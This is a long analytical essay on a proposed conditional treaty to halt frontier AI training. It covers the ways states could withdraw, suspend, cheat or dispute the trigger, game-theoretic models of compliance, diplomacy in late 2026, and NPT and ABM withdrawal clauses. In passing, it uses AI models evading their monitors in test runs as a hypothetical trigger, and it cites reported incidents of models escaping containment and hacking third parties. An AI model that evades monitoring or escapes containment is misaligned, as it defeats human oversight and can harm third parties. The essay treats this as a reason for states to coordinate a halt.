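# Withdrawal and reneging when a conditional AI halt takes effect

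## The proposal for a conditional AI halt, and the ways a state can drop out of it

A conditional AI halt is a treaty commitment to stop training the most advanced AI systems once an agreed danger sign appears. States would make the commitment before it forbids anything they are doing. No state has signed such a treaty. The best-known version comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit based in the Netherlands. The main doubt about it is whether governments would still stop once stopping had become expensive.

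Here, *compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *Frontier training* means training models at or beyond the highest level of capability yet reached. The *trigger* is the finding or event that brings the dormant duty to halt into effect, and *activation* is the moment when the parties declare the trigger met and the halt becomes binding.

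### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten, the observatory's director, proposed the treaty in TIME in November 2024. He built on "if-then commitments", which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had proposed in the journal *Science* earlier that year. These are promises that take effect if dangerous capabilities appear in frontier systems. Barten turned them into obligations between states. The signatories, at a minimum the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to the point where humans could no longer control it. The AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when AI had come too close. Narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, would be exempt. So would a more general system if its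 developer could show a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which Barten gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the article into a list of provisions. The treaty would set a threshold of training compute, which the institutes would choose and revise. Earlier proposals by other groups range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes judged that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several rival proposals, they make no exception for an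 international research laboratory.

The two versions differ in ways that matter for compliance. Barten's article would stop all potentially unsafe training in every member state. The 2025 provisions would stop only the model that failed, so one developer would halt while a competitor abroad carried on until its own model failed too. A government would find that much harder to accept than a general stop. The 2025 provisions also have wider grounds for a halt, including malicious use and malfunctions short of loss of control. They replace Barten's figure of 0.002% with a reference to "quantified levels", and a footnote cites the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. That goal is 0.01% a year, five times looser than Barten's figure, and neither number comes from any analysis of AI.

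The test also has a gap. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only when the institutes determine that it does. They don't say what happens when the institutes can't settle the question either way, which may well be the usual case given how immature the testing of AI models still is. Replying to a reader in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (Otto, 2024), which he posted under his first name, Barten wrote that others would have to fill in "the crucial question of when to pause". Neither version of the proposal contains any terms for leaving.

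### What the duty costs before and after activation

Barten's article describes all current AI as far below the dangerous level and therefore unaffected by the treaty. A state that signed on those terms would give up nothing it had or was about to have, which supporters consider the design's main merit. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a conditional treaty avoids the need to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive. Some forecasters expect it within two or three years and others in a decade, but the treaty would restrict development only when the threat gets close. An immediate worldwide pause, which the campaign group PauseAI wants, would require governments to accept the loss now, and Barten thought many would refuse.

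The treaty would impose some obligations even while dormant. Under the 2025 provisions, cloud companies would have to check their customers and report how much compute they use, developers would undergo security audits, and inspectors might visit data centres. For a government that dislikes foreign inspectors, this would be a burden from the first day. Still, no developer would have to abandon a model while the treaty was dormant.

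States make their main sacrifices all at once, when the halt takes effect. Developers stop their training runs, and the data centres built for those runs lose their main purpose. The leading state can no longer extend its lead, and the state behind has to accept its position for as long as the halt lasts. The halt begins just after testers have found that AI has become extraordinarily capable, which is when a government is likely to want more of it most.

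Frudd (2026), *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report on President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in November, gives some idea of how Washington would see the cost of a halt. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation of AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, which is short for "super intelligence". He was not talking about a halt, but a halt in force would threaten value on about that scale and stop a race he considers decisive. China's leaders may well reason in the same way, though the report doesn't include their views on this. One of Barten's critics, commenting under Otto (2025), *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, had already compared the problem to climate policy, where large economies have resisted costs they consider disproportionate.

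One response is to drop the condition. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A ban that binds at signature also reveals immediately which states are unwilling to halt, because they refuse to sign. Under a conditional treaty, the same states can sign, and the others learn their real position only after activation. However, a ban that the United States or China will not sign leaves frontier training unchanged.

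### Five ways of dropping out

Orvia and Tamrin are two invented states, and Orvia's best laboratory is nine months ahead of Tamrin's. Both have joined a treaty modeled on Barten's article, with some details the real proposal lacks. A party may leave on six months' notice. Each state's institute tests the models trained at home and accepts the other's results. If any model in either country evades its monitors in more than ten out of a hundred test runs, both states must stop all training above the compute threshold. In March, Orvia's newest model evades its monitors in seven runs out of a hundred. Its successor will finish training in September, and the engineers expect it to do so in more than ten.

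Orvia can leave before the halt takes effect. If it gives notice in April, it is free in October, and it has broken no promise because no halt was due. Leaving before activation is therefore not *reneging*, which means any failure to carry out the halt once it is due. But if Orvia's institute tests the new model in September and reports a score of twelve, the halt binds Orvia for its last few weeks as a member. Orvia would like the test to happen in October instead, and its own institute schedules the test. Tamrin can guess from the April notice what Orvia's engineers expect, months before any result is published. Orvia's departure would end a treaty with only two members. In a larger treaty, the remaining states would have to decide whether to stop without the leader.

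Suppose instead that Orvia stays. The score in September is twelve, the two governments declare the trigger met, and training stops on the 15th. On 1 October Orvia gives notice of *withdrawal*, which means leaving by the treaty's procedure, after which its duties no longer bind it. It may train again on 1 April. Until then it has to keep the halt, and Tamrin has six months to bargain, threaten, or give notice itself. Orvia can use that time to buy chips, prepare data and run experiments below the threshold, so its programme loses rather less than six months.

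In a *suspension*, a state stops performing some or all of its duties but remains a party. In October, Orvia announces that Tamrin has turned inspectors away from one site, and that Orvia will not observe the halt until Tamrin lets them in. Orvia resumes training the same week but keeps exchanging test results and attending meetings. Whether the law allows this depends on the grounds, but in practice Tamrin cannot tell whether Orvia has stopped temporarily or left for good. If Orvia does mean to come back, a harsh response could drive it out permanently.

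Orvia might also announce that it has stopped and then carry on in secret. The central dilemma, according to Metacast's description of the podcast *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, is that parties have a strong commercial or military temptation to break the rules and cheating may be hard to detect. Scholefield and colleagues sort the methods of checking into four groups. They consider customs and financial data the most feasible, followed by remote sensing (such as satellite images), then inspections, and then monitoring devices in the chips themselves, which need more research. A new data centre of frontier size would probably be difficult to hide from all of these. Orvia could cheat more easily inside the buildings that Tamrin already knows about. Experts disagree on whether a compute threshold should count only a model's main training run or also the later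 refinement that makes it more capable. If Orvia spends the winter improving the September model, whether it has cheated depends on which of these the treaty counts.

The last way out is to deny that the trigger was met. Orvia's government announces that the September test was faulty and that a second test, with slightly different instructions to the model, produced a score of nine. Orvia therefore claims that no halt is required and that it has not broken the agreement, even though it has neither withdrawn from the agreement nor suspended it.

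The proposal looks weakest in its reliance on national institutes to test models. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the instructions can shift test results significantly, and that the UK's institute does not claim its tests can certify a system as safe. They also note that an institute may have the access and security clearance for the deepest tests only on models developed in its own country. In that case, Tamrin's experts could not repeat Orvia's test. Barten trusts the institutes because they are public bodies and so independent of the private laboratories, but Orvia's institute would still answer to Orvia's government. At the time of the 2025 paper, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. Even if Orvia conceded that the trigger had been met, it could have its own regulator certify that its laboratory's next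 model fell under the 0.002% exemption.

Better tests would help. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion of tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether AI help lets non-experts make a biological weapon. There is no obvious equivalent trial for loss of control.

A real government would probably combine these methods. Orvia could give notice in October and dispute the September result while the notice runs. By April the notice would have run out, and it would not matter who had been right about the score.

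### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than a halt. After the summit of September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He made no commitment to slow development. Ten days later, Frudd reports, he told CNBC that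 the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead".

The exchange of testing methods may matter more than it appears to. A treaty like Barten's would require two institutes to accept each other's findings, which they cannot do unless each knows how the other tests.

Trump went a little further on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, and announced that the two would put "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. But the White House did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.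 Trump has meanwhile vowed to oppose "anything to control or stifle" the technology. He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other governments have acted in the same weeks, mostly without the United States and China, the two that matter most. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories on 9 November, including France and Canada but neither of those two, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agree on the need for predictable regulation, quick results on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. By 23 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was counting 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

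On that day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by calling for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year, though in the words dpa-AFX quotes he asked them only to "begin discussions". The closing text is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference on autonomous weapons had ended two days earlier with an agreement to hold two more years of talks but no binding limits, in the fourteenth year of states' work on the subject.

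## Why a state's reasons for leaving change when the halt begins

Orvia signed its treaty with Tamrin willingly, but a fortnight after the halt began it wanted to train again. Its government could have judged its interests correctly both times. When it signed, it promised to stop training in return for Tamrin stopping too, and it thought that a good exchange. Once both countries had stopped, Orvia already had what it wanted from Tamrin, and it only had to decide whether to keep its own promise.

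Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because the promiser benefits from making it but no longer benefits from keeping it once the other side has acted on it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises silence, but both men know that he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess a secret that would ruin him or, if he has none, commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper. The promise becomes believable because breaking it would now hurt the victim.

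*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an online summary of the book, points out that a threat, like a promise, commits whoever makes it to something that may not be narrowly rational when the time comes. A halt treaty needs both, since each state promises to stop and threatens to start again if the other cheats, and a state might not follow through on either.

### A long future makes a deal easier to keep and harder to strike

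States have one advantage over the kidnapper's victim, which is that they go on dealing with each other. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled a treaty in two stages. Two states first hold out against each other over which of two possible deals to adopt. They then live under the deal, and each can gain for a while by cheating. If either catches the other, both abandon the deal for good. Fearon shows that a deal survives if, for each state,

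discount rate × detection lag ≤ ln [(gain from cheating + cost of collapse) ÷ (gain from cheating − benefit of the deal)]

Gains and losses are yearly amounts, and the discount rate measures how much less a government cares about next year than about this one. In an example with invented numbers, which are not Fearon's, the deal is worth 0.5 a year to each state, each state loses 1 a year if the deal collapses, and governments discount by 10% a year. If a state gains 2 a year by cheating, the deal survives even when cheating takes almost seven years to detect. If it gains 10 a year, the deal survives only if cheating is detected within about eighteen months.

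Activation could cause such a jump in the gain from cheating. It could also raise the loss from collapse, because an unrestrained race looks worse after a danger finding. If that loss also rises to 10, the tolerable lag goes back above seven years. So the formula can't show whether activation makes a halt easier or harder to keep without an estimate of which number rises more.

Fearon's less familiar result is that the longer states expect a deal to last, the longer each will hold out for better terms, because those terms are worth more. When neither side knows how much the other suffers from having no deal, his model gives an average delay of about eleven years at a discount rate of 10%, and about twice that at 5%. But in another of his examples, where states suffer heavily without a deal, they settle within a year 63% of the time even in the slowest equilibrium. Still, governments have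 reason to hold out for better terms in a halt that could freeze two rivals in their relative positions for years.

A conditional halt lets two governments put off much of their dispute. They can sign while they still disagree about how to score a test, but the disagreement returns on the day the score matters. When Orvia produces a second test with a score of nine, it may be cheating, or it may be trying to renegotiate the agreement by threatening a race. Fearon treats these as different kinds of problem, but Tamrin would find it hard to tell which one it faced.

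Fearon also points to a selection effect. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously. They stay away, sign something vague, or discuss how to make monitoring feasible. The deals that scholars can study are therefore mostly ones the parties expected to hold, which may be why case studies so rarely find negotiators worrying about cheating. That record offers little reassurance about a conditional halt, which requires so little at first that a government can sign it without asking whether anyone could enforce it.

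His model fits a halt badly in one respect. A state that cheats suffers because the other state permanently stops cooperating, but this matters only if the other state can still do harm later. A government that expects its next AI model to decide the contest may not care. Fearon mentions the related problem that nobody has a reason to comply on the known last day of a deal, but he gives it little weight because players who are unsure of the date can still cooperate. Nobody would know the last day of an AI race either, but everyone would learn from the halt's activation that it had come closer.

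### Gan's four outcomes

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers in a pause that is already in force, so it describes the period after activation. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted a test for Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction".

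Gan models a leader and a follower, each choosing at a review date whether to pause or to advance in secret. The value of an outcome to a state depends on what survival is worth to it regardless of who controls AI (Y), what sole control would add (Z), and the share of control it expects if neither side wins outright (χ). Developing AI costs c, and pausing to the end costs a smaller amount, d. A catastrophe wipes out Y and Z, and its probability is p₀ if neither state advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do.

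| What happens | Payoff to the state | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| It advances alone and the rival does not answer | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both race | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and χ at one half in the baseline. The three risks are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the costs are 0.8 and 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state. A *breakout*, meaning a return to forbidden development to gain a lead before others can respond, is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

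A state does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Without monitoring, both advance and each gets 1.0, when each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and signing a treaty does not change the payoffs.

### What it takes to hold both states

Gan adds inspectors. Both states pay for a common level of monitoring m, the average number of findings inspectors would make each month if a secret programme were running. Monitoring costs each state 27 × m. A finding helps only if it arrives within the *response window*, the time in which the other state can still act usefully. If it does, the other state restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it had hoped for.

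Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter. Gan's condition is

m ≥ ln [(breakout − race) ÷ (cooperation − race)] ÷ window

With the baseline values, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Each state must also prefer bearing the cost of monitoring to racing. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither state will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

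The policing that satisfies this is weak. With a window of twelve months, an m of 0.032 is enough, which gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time and the government attempting it a 68% chance of success. That government complies only because the gamble's average payoff is exactly the 2.5 it gets by complying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says Plan A's designers aim for an agreement that is impossible to cheat on, and worth having even if the other side is trying its hardest to cheat. Gan's deterrence falls far short of that. By his formula, holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take an m of 0.19, more than three times what either state would pay for. Defence ministries tend to think about the 68% chance that a breakout succeeds, and it is hard to imagine one accepting it.

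Deterrence also depends on the injured state being willing to restart, and Gan states when it would be:

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side is the share of control that the state recovers by racing, discounted by the chance that everyone survives. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else the state values. At baseline the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat is believable. If a race is dangerous enough, the threat is no longer believable, because the injured state would prefer to let the rival go ahead.

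Gan's own scenario fails in this way at the start. The baseline risks represent the stakes as governments perceive them, and they are milder than those his simulation produces. In his scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a 36-month pause that both sides keep carries 2.3%. At those odds the leader would not respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to respond becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In Gan's much milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the states gain so little from cooperating that they will pay for monitoring only until month 0.1.

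### The window shrinks while everyone complies

*Catch-up time* is how long a lagging state that resumes development needs to reach the leader's frozen level. Gan starts the follower six months behind and gives it a catch-up time of twelve months. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that leak out of the leader's laboratories. As the gap closes, it has less to borrow and must finish with its own research.

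Data centre construction continues during a halt that stops only training. In Gan's calibration, the stock of compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. A secret programme that starts in the second year can therefore use far more compute than one that starts on the first day, even though neither side's AI has improved. This shortens the catch-up time and therefore the response window, so deterrence needs more monitoring.

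| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed, m | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and complying becomes worth less than that between month 18 and month 24. Gan puts the date at month 18.9.

How a state would leave also changes around month 18.9. If it leaves openly, the other state resumes development at once, so the state that left gets at most the race payoff of 1.0. Before month 18.9 that is worse than complying, so a tempted state has a strong reason to cheat in secret instead. After month 18.9, both states find open withdrawal attractive because neither wants to keep paying for the inspectors. A notice period would run on the same timeline.

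How long the agreement can last depends on several assumptions. If both states do the same amount of safety research under inspection, the risk during the pause falls, cooperation becomes worth more, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, where Gan's calculation stops for a different reason, because the 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the first day. The agreement can last only until month 10.9 if either restarting takes two months or compute doubles every three months. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it could start at the baseline monitoring cost.

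Powell argued similarly in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars because the side growing stronger can't bind itself to be generous later. Tingley adds that, in such cases, conflict becomes more likely when the two sides are more likely to keep dealing with each other, since the side that expects to lose ground has more to fear from the future. The shift is harder to see in Gan's pause because the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, and only the speed at which one country could close it changes.

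The dates deserve little trust. Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for Y and Z. He also chose the branch risks and the monitoring cost as illustrations, while the lag, the catch-up time and the overall danger come from judgements in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan derives the follower's window from his physical model, but he assumes the leader's stays at twelve months for the whole pause, even though the leader's compute grows too. If the leader's window shrinks in the same way, and twelve months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

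Catching up may not even be worth anything. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that stays frozen for all 36 months. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. As Gan says, the breakout payoff therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to disable its rival. He also assumes that findings are public and always true, but Orvia's dispute over a score of twelve suggests they won't be.

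Even if these objections hold, each month of compliance makes a breakout quicker as long as compute keeps growing during the halt. The remedies are to make monitoring cheaper or to slow the growth of usable hardware, and Gan's model suggests that a pause as long as Plan A's five years would need one or both.

### The danger finding changes the payoffs

Gan keeps the four payoffs fixed for the whole pause. In a conditional halt they would change when the halt begins, because the finding that triggers it is also evidence about how dangerous further training is. The cases below, which are not Gan's, put different numbers into his formulas.

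Suppose that Orvia and Tamrin start with the baseline payoffs, and the September test convinces both governments that even a lone advance carries a 34% risk of catastrophe, rather than the 20% they had assumed. If nothing else changes, a breakout is now worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as complying. Above 34%, each state prefers to comply as long as the other does, even without inspectors to deter it.

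Tamrin and Orvia may still end up racing. If Tamrin expects Orvia to advance, it gets 1.0 by racing and less than 0.5 by waiting. Suppose both believe that advancing alone carries the same 40% risk as racing. Complying then yields 2.5 if the other complies and 0.4 if it doesn't, while advancing yields 2.2 and 1.0 in the same cases. Each should therefore comply only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Inspectors would still help by reassuring each side that the other has stopped.

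A finding that made a lone advance look more dangerous would presumably make a race look more dangerous too. If the race risk is always twice the lone risk, the payoffs become:

| Risk of a lone advance / of a race | Both pause | Lone breakout | Both race | Wait while the rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 28% / 56% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 34% / 68% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
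| 40% / 80% | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the halt needs no enforcement. Between 28% and 34%, the halt is less stable than it was before the finding. Breaking out is still better for a state than complying, but the injured state would now rather wait than race, so no state can credibly threaten to restart. A moderately frightening test result could therefore harm the halt more than a mild or a terrifying one. This depends on the baseline values and on the assumption that the two risks rise together, and I would not rely on the exact range.

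Tamrin is more likely than Orvia to doubt the finding, since it is nine months behind and has no model that evades its monitors. It has only the Orvian institute's word for the score, and it may suspect Orvia of exaggerating to keep its lead during the halt. If Tamrin disbelieves the finding, a breakout is still worth 3.2 to it and compliance 2.5. Orvia's sincere alarm doesn't make Tamrin any easier to deter, and monitoring has to be strong enough for whichever state is more tempted.

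Orvia's alarm may help Tamrin. If Orvia believes that a race would carry a 68% risk, it prefers waiting (0.46) to racing (0.16), so a Tamrin that knows this can exploit Orvia's caution and advance without fear that Orvia will race. If Orvia believes that advancing alone has become riskier but still puts the risk of a race at 40%, it would race if Tamrin advanced. Without inspectors, though, it would expect Tamrin to cheat and would restart anyway.

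Orvia might equally be the doubter. Its engineers may have seen twelve evasions in a hundred runs and concluded that they know how to fix the problem.

### The same finding as a sign of power

A model capable enough to trigger a halt is probably also capable enough to be worth having. A Center for American Progress commentary published before the September summit cites incidents in which models escaped containment and hacked third parties as a sign of "unprecedented offensive cyber abilities" and a reason for the two governments to buy time. A general could treat the same incidents as a reason to ask for more compute.

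In Gan's formulas this reading raises Z, the value of sole control. If Z doubles from 4 to 8, complying is worth 4.3 and a breakout with a 34% risk is worth 5.1. The risk at which a breakout stops being worthwhile rises from 34% to 43%. A state that complies already has a 90% chance of keeping half of control, so once the risk of a lone advance reaches 55%, no prize is large enough to make a breakout worthwhile. A finding would have to be very bad to convince a government that the risk was that high.

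Governments already talk about Z in extreme terms. Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare that the race is misguided, but they report that its participants believe the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation. Trump has spoken of the race similarly. A leader who holds such views before activation will probably take a frightening test result as proof that the prize is near.

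A danger finding could instead make states more willing to accept a halt. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a story many AI safety advocates tell, in which the danger becomes obvious, the US government "wakes up", and a treaty with China becomes politically thinkable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a nuclear precedent. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more, and states that shared his fear later accepted inspections they would otherwise have thought too intrusive. Finke also expects governments to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields, and so to want a way out. Fear after a danger finding might last for the first months of a halt and fade after a year without an accident, just as the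 response window is shrinking.

A state's reasons for leaving would depend heavily on what kind of test sets off the halt. Evidence that a model evades its monitors is mostly evidence of danger, because a government can't make much use of a system it doesn't control. Evidence that a model can break into foreign networks or speed up AI research raises Z at least as much as it raises the risk. Some part of the government will want to keep a model that fails a test for malicious use, one of the grounds in the 2025 provisions.

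## How treaty withdrawal clauses work

Orvia's notice of 1 October was lawful because the treaty in that invented example allowed either party to leave on six months' notice. Real security treaties allow something similar, and most use nearly the same wording. This wording, called an *extraordinary-events clause*, lets a state withdraw if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Negotiators of a conditional halt would probably start from this clause, which dates from 1963 and was not written for a duty like the halt.

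### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known clause of this kind is Article X.1 of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text. Article X.1 is three sentences long, and the negotiators argued over most of it.

The withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, trace these words to a disagreement between the superpowers. The Soviet negotiators thought a state could always leave a treaty and feared that a detailed clause might imply otherwise. The Americans insisted on a clause because they thought the Senate would not ratify the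 treaty without one. The compromise affirms the sovereign right first and then attaches conditions to it.

The right to withdraw depends on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty". This phrase comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) gives its history. It was written by Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively. In 1963 the British and Americans brought a draft to Moscow that listed specific grounds, such as a violation by another party or a threatening test by a state outside the treaty. They had China in mind, which was expected to test soon. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, did not want the text to hint at China, so the negotiators chose a phrase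 that covered Chinese tests without mentioning them.

During the NPT talks, governments read the phrase even more loosely. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, said the dissolution of NATO or the outbreak of war would qualify, although neither is about the spread of nuclear weapons. This suited West Germany and Italy, which wanted to be free to reconsider if NATO broke up.

The events must also "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests. Brazil wanted to include circumstances that "may arise", and Nigeria wanted to include developments "likely to jeopardize" a country's interests, but neither proposal succeeded. Read literally, the clause requires a government to point to something that has already happened, so a suspicion that a rival will cheat next year is not enough.

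A state that wants to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and state the events it relies on to justify leaving. The negotiators took the three-month period and the notice to parties from the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of events. Brazil objected that some Council members might not belong to the treaty, and Romania tried to delete the requirement for a statement. Bunn and Rhinelander report in *NPT Withdrawal* that the Soviet delegate agreed with Brazil that the additions limited the right to leave, but defended them by citing the Council's responsibility for international peace.

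Nielsen and Simpson also found that the negotiators thought almost entirely about withdrawals provoked by someone else, either a party that broke the treaty or an outsider that built a bomb. After activation, a conditional halt would have to deal with members that want to leave without any such provocation.

### Who judges the reasons

Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that the clause is self-judging, meaning that the withdrawing state alone decides whether its reasons meet the test. He relies on the wording, under which a party may leave "if it decides" that the events have occurred, and its statement covers the events "it regards" as dangerous. The only limit he accepts is good faith, the general duty to carry out treaties honestly, so a government may be mistaken about its reasons but may not invent a pretext. The United States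 conceded much of this in 2007, when it told other NPT members that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal made for "frivolous or improper" reasons.

Joyner also adopts the view of Masahiko Asada, a Japanese international lawyer, that a defective notice doesn't invalidate a withdrawal. If a state forgets to notify some parties or explains itself badly, it has broken a procedural duty and may owe reparation, but it has still left. Asada compares this to the UN Charter's requirement that a state fighting in self-defence report to the Security Council. Few lawyers would say that a state which fails to report was not defending itself.

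Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is qualified, because there would be little point in sending reasons to the Security Council if nobody could judge them. Bunn and Rhinelander go further, saying the Council can delay an exit, attach conditions to it or forbid it. During the treaty talks, Egypt said that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power". Bunn and Timerbaev interpret this as support for the draft, while Nielsen and Simpson present it as a request for tighter limits, which Egypt did not get.

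The self-judging reading seems stronger. The British-American draft of 1963 would have let a state that wanted to leave call a conference to assess the situation, but the negotiators dropped the idea. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council may review and judge a state's reasons but may not veto its exit. Bunn and Rhinelander themselves trace the Council's power to the UN Charter, which lets it act against any threat to peace. So a state can lawfully leave the NPT, but the Council can still order it not to build a bomb.

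In an AI halt, this power would be of little use against the states that matter most, the United States and China, because each can veto any order against itself. China also used its position to prevent an order against North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

The duty to give reasons still has some use, because it gives other governments an early warning and a specific claim to dispute. If Orvia had to put in writing that Tamrin was cheating, Tamrin could invite inspectors to check. But governments that have tried to go further have mostly failed. In 2004 Germany proposed that a state in breach of the NPT should not be able to withdraw, and France proposed that the Security Council could bar a departing state from using nuclear material and equipment it had acquired as a member. According to Ford's article in the *Fletcher Forum*, the only result was a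 non-binding Security Council resolution in 2009, which encouraged suppliers to secure a right to the return of such items and urged states to make permanent inspections a condition of supply.

### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Under Article XV, an extraordinary-events clause, either side could withdraw with six months' notice. The treaty set up a commission where either side could raise complaints, but it had no power to impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

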